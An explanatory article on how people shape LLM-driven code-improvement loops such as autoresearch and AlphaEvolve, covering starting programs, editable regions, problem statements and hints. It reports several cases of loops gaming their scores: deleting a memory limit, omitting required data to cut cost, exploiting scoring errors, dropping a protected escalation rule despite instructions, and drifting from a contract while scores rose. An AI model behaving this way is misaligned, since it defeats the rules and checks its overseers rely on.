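# Human Effort in Automated Code-Improvement Loops Run by Language Models

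## How an automated improvement loop works and where people enter it

In an automated improvement loop, a large language model repeatedly edits a piece of software. After each edit, a computer runs the new version and scores it, and the score guides the next edit. The software may be a single function, a script that trains another model, a prompt, or the harness of an AI agent, which is the code that gives a language model tools, context and rules for acting. Engineers use these loops to speed up low-level code, look for new algorithms and build machine-learning pipelines.

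People write the program that an automated improvement loop starts from, the problem statement, the scoring code and the settings that decide what the model sees. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) found that such set-up choices can decide whether a loop succeeds, and that earlier research had rarely spelled them out. Once started, a loop can run overnight or for days with nobody watching, which is why people often call it autonomous. Some of the people who set up loops also step in while they run.

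In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to rewrite one function inside an otherwise fixed program. One resulting program built a larger cap set (a collection of points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions than any previously known. AlphaEvolve, from the same laboratory in 2025, extended the edits to whole files of code. Both systems keep a pool of good programs and build new candidates from it, whereas autoresearch, the small project that made automated improvement loops popular in March 2026, improves a single program step by step.

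### The parts of a loop

The *artifact* is whatever the loop edits. People usually let the model edit only part of it, the *editable region*. The *optimiser* proposes the edits and consists of the language model, its prompt and its search procedure. *Execution* means running the edited artifact. The *evaluator* is the code or procedure that scores the run, and the *acceptance rule* is the test a new version must pass to replace the current one. *Memory* is a record of earlier attempts and their scores.

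Minchul Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, wrote the routine out for other economists. The version here adapts the one that Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, gives:

```
current    = starting artifact
best_score = evaluate(run(current))
memory     = [current, best_score]

repeat until the budget runs out:
    context   = instructions + current + memory
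    candidate = optimiser(context)      # edits the editable region only
    score     = evaluate(run(candidate))
    add candidate and score to memory
    if score is better than best_score: # acceptance rule
        current    = candidate
        best_score = score

return current, memory
```

The variable `context` holds the *learning context*, which is everything the optimiser receives before it proposes an edit. A candidate that crashes gets no valid score, so the loop drops it and goes back to the current version.

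A loop's memory has to be stored outside the model, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text per session. When Shin's coding agent reached that limit, a small script started a new session, which read the log and the version history and continued the work. The instructions also required the agent to log each result before deciding whether to keep the change, so that an interruption between the two steps would lose nothing. Other loops store less. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a coding agent writes prediction models that are meant to be easy to interpret, and the memory is one spreadsheet-style file with each model's name, basic idea and scores.

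### The simplest case: autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy built *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) to let a coding agent improve the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor. It uses three files to divide the work between people and the agent.

- `program.md` contains the instructions for the agent, in plain English. People write and revise it.
- `prepare.py` downloads the training data, prepares it and contains the evaluation code. Nobody edits it during a run.
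- `train.py` contains the small model and its training procedure. The agent edits this file only, and may change anything in it.

The agent changes `train.py`, trains the small model for five minutes and checks its validation bits per byte, a score that measures how well the model predicts text it did not train on (lower is better). The agent keeps the change if the score improves and discards it otherwise. At five minutes per experiment, it can run about 12 experiments an hour and about 100 in a night.

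The time limit affects what the loop can find. Every version gets the same five minutes, so large and small models are compared on equal terms. A design that needs an hour to show its advantage will lose, however good it is. Karpathy points out that the loop therefore finds the best model for one particular machine in that time, and that people with different hardware cannot compare their results. He says the loop may edit only one file so that the changes stay small enough for someone to review.

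VentureBeat reported that in one overnight run the agent completed 126 experiments and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a drop of just under 3%. In a later two-day run, the agent carried out about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, roughly one for every 35 experiments. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the same 20 changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. This result is more informative than the overnight one because it shows that the gains carried over to a model the loop had not tuned.

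Some critics replied that this was AutoML, the older practice of searching automatically for good model designs and settings. Karpathy answered that the older searches were far weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from its previous experiments. Kahn also distinguishes autoresearch from an AI system that rewrites itself. The agent tunes a different, much smaller model and stays the same throughout the experiments.

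The pattern needs little more than a score that a computer can produce quickly. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) applies it to aligning text with recordings of Quran recitation, starting from a stub that gives no answers. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a variant on Liquid, his company's twenty-year-old template software.

### The formal version

Autoresearch returns one number per experiment. Many loops return more, and a notation that covers both kinds comes from Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan (2024), in *Trace is the Next AutoDiff*. They call it Optimization with Trace Oracle, or OPTO, and define a problem by three things:

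(Θ, ω, T)

Θ, the *parameter space*, is the set of all versions the editable region could take, and θ is one of them. ω, the *context*, is fixed information that helps the optimiser interpret feedback. It can be as short as "Minimize a loss function" or "Follow the feedback". T, the *Trace Oracle*, is whatever runs θ and reports what happened. It returns a pair:

T(θ) = (f, g)

Here g is the *execution graph*, a record of the run in which each node is an input, a parameter or an intermediate result, and the arrows show which values were used to produce which others. The *feedback*, f, applies only to the output node and may be a score, an error message or a hint in ordinary language. The optimiser uses ω to interpret f and g, picks a new θ, and the cycle repeats.

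Nie and colleagues illustrate the graph with a customer-support agent that works in two steps. The first takes a customer's question x and a search query θ₁, and fetches some documents o from a database. The second takes those documents and a writing instruction θ₂, and produces the answer y. The graph is then

(x, θ₁) → o, and (o, θ₂) → y.

Suppose the feedback on y is that the answer describes the wrong refund policy. That feedback alone doesn't show whether to change the query or the writing instruction. The graph lets the optimiser check the documents in o. If the right policy is missing, the query is at fault; otherwise, the second step misused it. Cheng and colleagues' main argument for recording execution is that a score alone measures how good a version is but doesn't show in which direction to change it. Ordinary neural-network training fits the same scheme, with the weights as θ,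 the network's computation as g and its error as f.

In autoresearch, Θ is every possible `train.py`, ω is roughly `program.md`, and T is the five-minute training run plus the evaluation code. How much of g reaches the optimiser varies from loop to loop. Shin instructs the agent to extract only the score after a successful run, and to read the last fifty lines of output after a crash. The agent can see the code it wrote but few of the intermediate values.

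The notation makes the human share easy to locate, since people choose Θ, ω and T before the first iteration in all of these examples. It leaves out an acceptance rule and changes to ω during a run, both of which matter in practice. Without an acceptance rule, any decision to keep or discard a version has to happen inside the optimiser. Because ω is fixed by definition, rewriting the instructions halfway through formally ends one problem and begins another, though users of these loops would probably call it steering.

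### How the loop differs from an agent retrying a task

When a coding agent fixes a bug, it writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again until the tests pass. Nie and colleagues call this cycle an agent loop and distinguish it from a learning loop, their term for an improvement loop. An agent loop is for completing one task, whereas a learning loop builds up experience over many attempts, and the failure of any single attempt matters little.

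A retry loop can run inside an improvement loop. Shin instructs the agent to fix trivial bugs, such as typos, and retry within the same experiment. If the idea itself is broken, the agent logs a crash and moves on to a new idea, which is a step in the improvement loop.

Autoresearch counts as an improvement loop because it has no passing score and each version it accepts becomes the base for the next edit. It is a borderline case, since working on one script with one metric can look like a single long task.

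### Three moments of human effort

People can put work into a loop before it runs (*specification*), while it runs (*intervention*) and after it has finished (*review*). Shin's study shows what each can involve. The task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of euro-area economic growth into one forecast with a smaller error. A simple average of the forecasts is known to be very hard to beat.

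The specification consisted of a contract of about 835 words, a fixed evaluator and a working codebase from an earlier published study. The contract named the one file the agent could edit, barred it from using future data and limited each experiment to 30 minutes. It also gave the error of the simple average, about 1.50, and a realistic target of 1.42 to 1.48. The codebase came with its own structure, documentation and starter code.

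Some of the work a loop depends on was done long before the loop began. Lütke's run on Liquid produced 93 accepted code changes from around 120 experiments and made the software 53% faster on its benchmark. Willison (2026) notes that the project already had 974 unit tests, small automatic checks that the code still behaves correctly, and he thinks the effort would have been impossible without them. Nobody wrote those tests for the loop, so a count of the hours Lütke spent on his prompt file would leave out the work of writing them. The agent's contribution is also hard to isolate. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) makes this point about purpose-built research harnesses, including autoresearch, whose fixed cycles can make an agent more reliable but also make it hard to separate the harness's contribution from the agent's ability.

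An intervention is a human change to the loop's goal, instructions, limits or code after the loop has started. Shin's design planned for none. He ran three independent searches totaling 661 experiments, under a contract that barred the agent from pausing to ask whether it should continue. The prompt in *Agentic-imodels* contains nearly the same instruction. Because the agents didn't ask for help partly due to these instructions, their not asking is weak evidence that they would not have benefited from it.

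Whether a change counts as an intervention also depends on whether one is considering a single run or the *campaign*, the whole series of runs on one problem. Karpathy expects people to revise `program.md` over time as they learn what works. Such a revision is part of the specification for the next run, but it is an intervention in the campaign. A report that describes only the last and best run will leave it out.

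Shin's review changed the conclusion about his agents' methods. On the data the agents had searched, all three final methods beat the simple average, with errors 14%, 49% and 19% lower. Shin then scored them once on 36 later quarters, which he assembled only after the searches ended. Two still beat the average, by 5.5% and 19%, and the third did 9% worse. The quarters are few and include the pandemic, so none of these differences is statistically reliable, and the language model may have learned something about the period in training. The drop from 49% to 19% is still a good reason not to trust a loop's own score without checking it.

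Shin also read the logs. The contract required the agent to tune one particular method and not to combine it with others. As the easy gains ran out, all three searches drifted away from that instruction in different ways, while their scores kept improving. The evaluator measured only forecast error, so the scores could not show the drift.

A reviewer may also find a fault that the evaluator never tested for. Dan Woods, a programmer, had Claude Code run 90 experiments to get a very large language model working on a laptop. The resulting version stored most of the model's weights at 2 bits each, and Claude judged its output indistinguishable from a 4-bit version's on the evaluations it had run. Willison thought the description of those evaluations lacked detail. Woods later found that the 2-bit version could no longer call external tools properly, so he went back to 4 bits. That version produced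 4.36 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with more than 5.5 for the 2-bit version.

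## The starting program: interfaces, documentation and starter code

Shin gave his agent a working codebase from a published study, whereas the loop for aligning Quran recitation began with a stub that returned no answers. People had put far more work into Shin's starting artifact than into the stub. Nie and colleagues divide the work of preparing a starting artifact into three components.

The *workflow structure* is the number of functions or files in the program, how they connect, and what each takes in and returns (its *signature*). A model allowed to rewrite one large function can reorganise everything inside it, whereas a model working on several connected functions has to respect the signatures between them.

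*Documentation* covers docstrings (descriptions inside a function), comments, manuals and README files. None of it changes what the program computes, but it influences how the optimiser edits the code. It can also contain hints on how to solve the problem, as a problem statement can.

The *initial implementation* is the starter code. Some people write only a function's signature and description, while others supply a complete solution for the model to improve. Starter code affects the first round of feedback, because an empty function fails and a working one gives the model a score to beat.

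### Choosing the editable region

In AlphaEvolve, people mark the editable region with two comments, `EVOLVE-BLOCK-START` and `EVOLVE-BLOCK-END`. The model may rewrite only the code between them.

Google Cloud, which offers AlphaEvolve as a paid service, teaches the method with a small geometry problem: place 26 circles in a square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The starting program puts one circle in the centre, eight in a ring around it and sixteen in a wider ring. It leaves the 26th at its default position in a corner, where it has almost no room to grow. This rough start is good enough here because the model can replace the whole layout. It cannot change the overlap checks or the scoring function, which are outside the markers.

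The placement of the markers determines what AlphaEvolve can search for. Google Cloud's *Define the search space and decision variables* gives the example of a pipeline that fits a statistical model. If the markers surround the whole tuning routine, AlphaEvolve can look for a different algorithm, but if they surround only the feature transformation, it keeps the linear model and looks for better formulas to feed into it. The guide also warns against making the search space too small. If the language model can only produce regressions with a single parameter, a grid search, which tries each value in a list, would suffice without it.

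The same guide suggests placing a library import outside the block when every solution has to use that library. This is a weak restriction in ordinary Python, because code inside the block can still import other libraries. Strictly banning them would require a check in the evaluator.

The markers can also determine what the model receives. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the prompt includes only the editable block by default, though Google recommends adding the surrounding code for problems that need complex structural reasoning. Under the default, the model is not given an explanation written above the first marker unless someone repeats it elsewhere in the prompt.

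More context does not always help. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, tried three open-source loops similar to AlphaEvolve on ten problems from computer-systems research. In Cloudcast, a problem about copying data between clouds cheaply, the model wasted iterations on details unrelated to the algorithm when the prompt exposed the simulator's internals. The researchers recommend giving the model just the signature of the target function and a few helpers. In another task, on balancing work across graphics processors, replacing custom code with ready-made library operations produced only trivial speed-ups. They suggest withholding such operations when the aim is a new algorithm.

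A small editable region also protects the constraints of the problem. In Prism, a task about placing AI models on graphics processors, Cheng, Liu and colleagues let the language model rewrite whole files. It deleted the variable that held the memory limit, and the new program caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. Allowing only small edits inside a marked block could have kept the model from changing that variable. In Cloudcast, a whole-file rewrite cut the cost by 90% by leaving out some of the data it had to send. The researchers advise starting with small edits and allowing whole-file rewrites only when the search needs bigger structural changes.

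### One function or several

Nie and colleagues tested workflow structure on two tasks from MLAgentBench, a set of machine-learning problems for AI agents. Both come from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. The Housing Price task is to write a program that predicts house sale prices, and the Spaceship Titanic task is to write one that classifies the passengers of a fictional spaceship.

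For each task, the researchers wrote the starting pipeline in two ways. In simplified form:

```
# Version 1: one editable function
def pipeline(data, target, test_data):           # fixed
    return train_model(data, target, test_data)

def train_model(data, target, test_data): ...    # editable

# Version 2: four editable functions
def pipeline(data, target):                      # fixed
    cleaned  = preprocess(data)
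    features = select_features(cleaned)
    model    = train_model(features, target)
    return predict(model, features)

def preprocess(data): ...                        # editable
def select_features(cleaned): ...                # editable
def train_model(features, target): ...           # editable
def predict(model, features): ...                # editable
```

The sketch shows how a function's signature can hinder a solution. In version 2, `select_features` never receives the target values, so it cannot pick the features that best predict house prices, and the model would have to move that work into `train_model`. In version 1, the model is free to arrange the steps differently. The advantage of version 2 is that it shows the model where the usual steps belong and lets it repair one without disturbing the others.

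The starting pipelines had equivalent documentation. Each of the separate functions had a docstring with guidance, constraints and modelling advice, and the single function's docstring combined them all. The search procedure was also the same for each pipeline, with an optimiser called OptoPrime making 20 edits per run with a memory of five. It worked with 80% of the training data, and its feedback came from scores on the other 20%. The version that scored best on that 20% produced the submission to Kaggle, whose test scores were not used in the search. Nie and colleagues ran each starting pipeline five times per task.

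| Task and starting structure | Mean score | Best score | Kaggle submissions that the best run beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceship Titanic, one function | 79.65% | 80.00% | 72.7% |
| Spaceship Titanic, many functions | 79.69% | 80.43% | 86.6% |
| Housing Price, one function | 0.135 | 0.129 | 75.6% |
| Housing Price, many functions | 0.147 | 0.141 | 54.6% |

The Titanic scores are accuracies, so higher is better, and the Housing scores are errors, so lower is better. Judging by the last column, structure makes a large difference, and which structure works better depends on the task.

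The Titanic part of this result is weak. The mean accuracies differ by 0.04 percentage points, and the best runs differ by 0.43 points, or about four more correct predictions per thousand passengers. That gain moves the result up by 14 percentile points because so many Kaggle competitors have nearly the same score. The best run on each side was also chosen from five by Kaggle score, so somebody who had to choose before submitting might have picked a different one.

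The Housing result is more convincing. The average one-function run had a lower error (0.135) than even the best many-function run (0.141), and the mean percentiles were 64.1% and 43.8%. Kaggle measures this error on a logarithmic scale, so the mean errors correspond to typical misses of roughly 14% of a house's price for one-function runs and 16% for many-function runs. ResearchAgent, an existing agent that Nie and colleagues ran with the same language model for comparison, averaged 0.149, only slightly worse than the loop with the many-function start.

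Two tasks are too few to show which problems suit which structure, and the experiment does not show why the order reversed. Since the docstrings were equivalent, it also cannot show how much documentation matters. The runs used an old model, Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2, between February and April 2025. Newer models may handle an awkward structure better, although scores still varied widely with the starting artifact in a 2026 sweep over agent harnesses (described in a later section).

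Some current tools limit this choice. Google has tested its coding-assistant skills for AlphaEvolve on one code location at a time, and Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* lists editing several blocks at once as not yet validated. A single block can still hold several functions, as it does in the circle program.

### Weak and strong starting programs

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a paper on how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that users typically begin with a naive, unoptimised solution. Starting from the best available program can lead to a worse result.

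Cheng, Liu and colleagues found this in a scheduling problem called Can't Be Late. Cloud companies rent out spare machines, known as spot instances, at 60% to 90% below the normal price, but can take them back at any moment. A scheduler switches between spot instances and regular machines to finish a job before its deadline as cheaply as possible. They had two policies from an earlier study to start from. The greedy policy uses spot instances until the job is in danger of missing its deadline. The stronger one, Uniform Progress, compares the job's progress with a steady schedule and rents a regular machine when the job falls behind.

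The loop did better when it started from the greedy policy. In about five hours, and for less than $30, it produced a scheduler that saved 6% more than Uniform Progress on average. Uniform Progress has to take every available spot instance, even one that will soon disappear. The new scheduler tracks how long spot instances have been lasting and sometimes waits for a better one. If the model had started from Uniform Progress, it would have had to abandon one of that policy's basic rules.

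Large changes like this often lower the score at first. In the load-balancing task, the model introduced a zigzag pattern for assigning work to processors, but the score did not improve, and sometimes the balance got worse. The pattern helped only once later programs used it in several stages, and the final program ran 13 times faster than a proprietary one from a leading AI laboratory. That loop kept a pool of programs, so an idea with a mediocre score could survive. A loop like autoresearch, which keeps only changes that improve the score, would probably have discarded it. The problem is worse with a strong starting program, because there are more ways to damage it than to improve it.

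*From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiments, a model repeatedly refined the best code found so far, starting each run from a different example algorithm. The runs followed distinct paths, which suggests that the starting code confines the search to solutions similar to it.

A search can also fail when its starting program is very weak. In a task called LLM-SQL, a program reorders a table before a language model reads it row by row. If consecutive rows begin with the same text, the model can reuse earlier computation. The search stagnated when it started from a program that did not reorder columns. When it started from the best published algorithm, it found a program that ran three times faster than that algorithm, with a similar rate of reuse.

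Cheng, Liu and colleagues recommend starting with three to five different programs, which a coding assistant can help to write. They tested this on LLM-SQL with a loop that divides its pool of programs into *islands*, groups that develop mostly on their own. The score never rose above 0.74 when every island started with the published algorithm, but one island reached 0.7755 when each started with a different program, ranging from basic to fairly sophisticated. The improvement is modest and comes from one problem, but the method takes little human effort. *TurboEvolve* (2026) automates part of the work by grouping similar starting programs and spreading them across the islands. It also warns that programs from outside sources can contain backdoors or licence conflicts, which the loop may carry into its results, so people still have to check where the code came from.

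More recent experiments give conflicting results on how much a strong start helps. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (Gestrin and Seipp, 2026) concerns planning software, which searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. The software uses a *heuristic*, an estimate of how far each situation is from the goal, to choose where to search next. One set of runs began with the blind heuristic, which gives no guidance, and the other with FF, a strong heuristic published in 2001. Each set had nine runs of 320 iterations, with three 2026 models used in turn.

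Scores ranged from 0.528 to 0.606 for runs that started from the blind heuristic and from 0.543 to 0.586 for those that started from FF. Three of the nine blind runs beat every FF run, though the worst run also started blind. The difference was clearer on 720 new planning tasks. FF solved 350 of them, and the best program developed from it, which computes the same estimates faster, solved 352. The blind heuristic solved 116, and the best program developed from it solved 368.

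This is some evidence that a strong starting program can keep a loop from finding better ones, but Gestrin and Seipp made only three runs per configuration and chose these programs by their results on the test tasks, which favours whichever group varies more. FF already solved every training problem, so programs that started from it could score higher only by solving them faster. Harder training problems might have left more room for new ideas.

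The best program from the blind start was a variant of FF. The prompt did not mention FF, and Gestrin and Seipp conclude that the models had memorised it. Similarly, when Cheng, Liu and colleagues started from a random scheduler for database transactions, the loop arrived at the best published method, probably because the model had seen it in training. A weak starting program can therefore make the human contribution look smaller than it is, because the model may bring decades of published research into the loop.

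The main evidence that a strong starting program helps comes from radio networks. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, write programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. They gave three methods the same number of proposals and scored the results on a scale where 0% is the performance of a baseline program and 100% is that of a reference that knows the true state of the radio channel. Asking for independent programs and keeping the best scored 16.3%, an improvement loop without a starting program scored 32.1%, and a loop with one scored 51.0%.

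Part of this advantage comes from the starting programs. A loop that began with one could always return it unchanged, so the result could not be worse than the start on the data used for the search. But the researchers used five different starting programs, so one lucky choice is unlikely to explain the gap.

The two experiments may disagree because Gestrin and Seipp used stronger models, which could already produce a good solution. On an unfamiliar problem, a loop that starts from nothing may use most of its attempts to reach what an expert could have supplied at the start. Neither experiment compared familiar problems with unfamiliar ones, so this is a guess. Until this is tested, running the loop from both a simple and a strong program is an easy precaution.

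### Freezing parts of a prompt

The editable region matters just as much when the artifact is a prompt. A company's prompt for an AI agent may contain task instructions next to safety rules, tool descriptions and output formats that other software depends on. Many prompt optimisers treat all of this as one editable text. Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026), in *SPLICE*, a project at Amazon Web Services, divide the prompt into blocks and let people freeze some of them. They write a prompt with m blocks as

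x = (v₁, …, v_m, π)

where v_i is the text of block i and π is the order of the blocks. Each block has a set of permitted texts, V_i. For a frozen block this set contains only the original text, so no edit available to the search can change it.

Freezing has a price, because the best prompt might need a change in a frozen block. Let F be the average reward a prompt earns, x₀ the starting prompt, x_all the best prompt when everything is editable, and x_mut the best prompt when some blocks are frozen. If the order of the blocks stays fixed and changes to the frozen blocks have diminishing returns, then

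F(x_all) − F(x_mut) ≤ (1/γ) × Σ max_v [F(x₀ with block i replaced by v) − F(x₀)]

The sum has one term for each frozen block, equal to the most that rewriting that block could gain if the rest of the starting prompt stayed the same. The number γ reflects how well these separate gains predict the gain from changing blocks together. Suppose rewriting each of two frozen blocks separately would add at most 1 point and 2 points. If γ is 1, freezing both loses at most 3 points. If γ is 0.5, it could lose up to 6, because changes that achieve little alone may work well in combination.

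The bound supports the sensible rule of freezing blocks that have little to do with the task score. But the bound is hard to use for an actual prompt, because Acharya and colleagues have no way to estimate γ.

They also tested a frozen rule that conflicts with the score. The task was to judge the sentiment of movie-review snippets. They added seven mandatory clauses to the agent's prompt, including a rule to escalate any snippet that mentioned "film" or "movie", which applied to 26% of the examples. The optimiser was rewarded only for accuracy, so the agent lost credit every time it obeyed that rule.

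The same optimiser ran under four conditions. The clauses were either frozen, editable as separate blocks, part of one large editable text, or editable but with an instruction not to edit them. In all three editable conditions, accuracy ended up about 10 percentage points higher than with frozen clauses, but a measure that also counted obedience to the clauses was about 17 points lower. The optimiser dropped the escalation rule, even when instructed not to edit it, and left the other types of clause alone because they did not reduce the reward.

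The experiment used one dataset and one target model, and the researchers designed the rule to conflict with the reward, so real conflicts may be milder. The instruction's failure still matters for loops like autoresearch, where plain-English instructions in `program.md` specify which files the agent should leave alone. An agent with write access to a file may edit it despite such instructions, whereas file permissions would block the edit.

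Freezing the escalation rule kept its wording intact, but the agent's compliance with it on the test examples fell from 96.5% with the starting prompt to 66.8% after optimisation, because changes to the surrounding text weakened the rule's effect. Acharya and colleagues do not yet know which of these changes are responsible, so they recommend testing the agent's behaviour as well as freezing the text.

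## The problem statement: search space and expert hints

Besides a starting program, people give an improvement loop a problem statement. In it they describe the form of an answer, which answers are valid and, often, how to look for a good one. The form and the validity rules determine the *search space*, the set of answers that the loop can return and the evaluator will accept. Suggestions about how to look for a good answer are *hints*.

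The search space can differ from Θ, the set of possible programs. In the circle-packing task, the model may write almost any code between the markers, but the program has to return 26 circles that fit in the square without overlapping. *EvoX* (2026), a paper on loops that also revise their own search strategy, writes X for the space of candidate solutions and s(x) for the score of a candidate x. If X is the set of valid answers, no loop can score higher than

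max s(x), over all x in X

whichever model proposes the edits. Enlarging X can raise this ceiling and never lowers it, though a larger space may take longer to search.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) deliberately lowered the best achievable score on the circle-packing task by adding a rule that no circle could have a radius above 0.1. The three search methods they ran all ended with the same sum of radii, 2.514. Without the rule, good packings reach about 2.64, and their largest circles have a radius of about 0.13.

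### A reformulation worked by hand

A rule like that is easy to spot, but in harder problems the restriction can be part of the mathematics that makes the problem computable.

One problem Google DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve concerns functions and their Fourier transforms. The Fourier transform f̂ of a function f describes f as a mixture of waves. Let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. If f is symmetric about zero, and neither f nor f̂ is positive at zero, the product A(f) × A(f̂) cannot fall below some positive limit, which mathematicians want to find. Each valid function's product is an upper bound on that limit, so lower products are better.

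No computer can search all such functions, so somebody has to choose a family. AlphaEvolve used one from a 2017 paper by three mathematicians, Gonçalves, Oliveira e Silva and Steinerberger:

f(x) = [α₀ + α₁H₄(y) + α₂H₈(y) + α₃H₁₂(y)] × e^(−πx²), where y = √(2π) × x

H₄, H₈ and H₁₂ are fixed Hermite polynomials, and the loop searches for good values of the coefficients α. Every function in this family is its own Fourier transform, so the product is A(f)². The coefficient α₀ must make f(0) equal zero.

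With α₁ as the only other coefficient, the problem takes a few lines. Since H₄(y) = 16y⁴ − 48y² + 12, the condition f(0) = 0 requires α₀ = −12α₁. For α₁ = 1, the bracket becomes

16y⁴ − 48y² = 16y²(y² − 3)

This is negative when y² < 3 and positive when y² > 3. Because y² = 2πx², the sign changes at x² = 3/(2π), so A(f)² is about 0.477. Other positive values of α₁ only stretch the function vertically, so optimising α₁ alone cannot change this result. Adding α₂ introduces one free parameter, the ratio of α₂ to α₁, and the best ratio gives 0.361.

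| Last coefficient allowed | Lowest bound | Where the bound comes from |
|---|---|---|
| α₁ | 0.477 | calculation by hand |
| α₂ | 0.361 | calculation by hand |
| α₃ | 0.3521 | AlphaEvolve, and every method that Gideoni and colleagues compared |
| α₇ | 0.3482 | the reformulation by Gideoni and colleagues |

The 2017 paper had already reached a bound of 0.3523 with coefficients up to α₃, so AlphaEvolve's search in the same space improved the bound by 0.0002. Allowing coefficients up to α₇ improved it by another 0.0039, and all three search methods found the new bound for $20 each. Part of this gain may come from rescaling the polynomials, which Gideoni and colleagues also did because the original ones have huge leading coefficients that cause numerical errors at high degrees.

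Choosing another family helped even more. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) had AlphaEvolve build the function from Laguerre polynomials and search for its double roots, the points where it touches zero without crossing. With twelve such points, the bound fell to 0.3216. Three other mathematicians have announced a bound of 0.3102 in unpublished work. Their function's structure suggests that it is not analytic (no power series describes it everywhere), and Georgiev and colleagues think finding it might require a different set-up.

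A second problem from the same collection concerns step functions, which are constant on each of a number of intervals. Higher scores are better, and none can exceed 1. When Gideoni and colleagues allowed only ten steps, their methods scored 0.867 or 0.868. AlphaEvolve first scored 0.8962 without that limit, and later 0.961 with 50,000 steps. The later run also lasted longer and found better optimisation methods, so the higher score cannot be attributed to the extra steps alone.

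### Simple searches against elaborate ones

If the ceiling matters so much, an elaborate search procedure may add little. Gideoni and colleagues tested this by comparing published systems with two very simple ones.

*Independent sampling* generates many programs without showing the model any previous attempt, then keeps the best. It has no feedback, so it is not an improvement loop. *Sequential sampling* generates programs in rounds. For the mathematical problems, each round had 20 programs, and the prompt for the next round included three programs picked at random from those that had run successfully. The search restarted after ten rounds. The prompt included scores, but they did not affect which programs were picked.

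The comparison covered four kinds of task, each with its own limit on resources.

| Task | Limit | Published system | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | equal or better on 4 | equal or better on 6 |
| Ten optimisation contests | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | better on 8 | better on 8 |
| Ten Kaggle competitions | 24 hours each | AIDE | equal or better on 2 | equal or better on 6 |
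| Agent harnesses for competition mathematics | about 50 harnesses | ShinkaEvolve and ADAS | no clear difference from ShinkaEvolve | not tested |

ShinkaEvolve is an open-source loop similar to AlphaEvolve, AIDE is a system built for Kaggle competitions, and ADAS designs agent harnesses. In the harness task, every automated search did worse than a hand-designed harness that runs the model on the same question several times and takes the most common answer. This was largely because the scoring was noisy.

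These results justify some doubt about elaborate search procedures, but Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, and another run might have changed the count. The Kaggle result also depended on an added debugging step, in which the model read the errors and tried again. Both simple methods got this step because almost no program ran without errors at first.

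Some methods fell short of the best result available in their search space. In one problem, the task is to arrange as many equal spheres as possible around a central one in eleven dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, but both simple methods stopped at 438 and ShinkaEvolve at 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert knowledge built into its set-up. Reformulating a problem therefore helps most once different methods have converged on the same answer, as they had with the Hermite polynomials.

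Other evidence suggests that many of the changes loops make stay within the formulation people supply. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) used a language model to classify the edits in 121 runs of four such systems. The most common edit was changing a numerical setting. Changes to the program's architecture were more likely to improve the score, but the loops made them less often.

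### How a hint can pass for a better search

ShinkaEvolve comes with a circle-packing prompt that contains the best known sum (2.635), optimisation routines to try, and advice that the circles should probably have different sizes, with larger ones towards the centre. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with one that only described the task, keeping the starting program and all other settings the same. It found the best packing in all three runs with the original prompt and in one of the three with the task description alone.

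At face value, the advice cut the average number of runs per success from three to one. Anyone comparing ShinkaEvolve, with its usual prompt, to a competitor with a bare prompt would wrongly credit the search procedure with this improvement. The comparison would also omit the developers' work. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the developers ran the system, looked at its mistakes and wrote advice to prevent them. If so, those early runs contributed to the result, but a count that starts with the finished prompt leaves them out.

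Six runs are weak evidence for the size of the effect. If the prompt made no difference, the advised runs would still get three of the four successes by chance one time in five.

The same advice did not help the simple methods. Independent sampling scored 2.626 with it and 2.632 without, and sequential sampling scored 2.621 with it and 2.636 without. This fits the suspicion that the developers wrote the prompt around the mistakes of one system. In an earlier version of the work, independent sampling did find the best packing after the researchers gave it a different kind of help, a function that calculates the largest possible radii for given centres. Giving every method the same prompt is fairer than letting each use its own, but it can still favour one of them. Publishing the prompt lets readers see how much of the answer people supplied.

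### Sixty-seven problems with AlphaEvolve

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. The researchers expect a conventional numerical study would have taken much longer to prepare, but they did not time one.

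The researchers could prepare each problem in a few hours because they had experience from earlier ones. In their first problem, they asked AlphaEvolve to propose a mathematical function directly. Each call to the language model produced only one candidate, so they used simple rules of their own to add thousands of variations of it. This restricted the search and did not work well. They also allowed arbitrary functions, and AlphaEvolve found irregular ones that exploited errors in the numerical scoring. In hindsight, they would have allowed only step functions with a fixed step size.

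That failure led to *search mode*, in which the model writes a program that looks for a good answer. The program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best answer so far, so one slow call to the language model can start a search through millions of candidates. In *generalizer mode*, the program has to solve the problem for every size n, and its score is an average over many sizes. People choose the mode, and so decide what to search for. Search mode tends to give better answers for one size, while generalizer mode can produce a formula that mathematicians can study.

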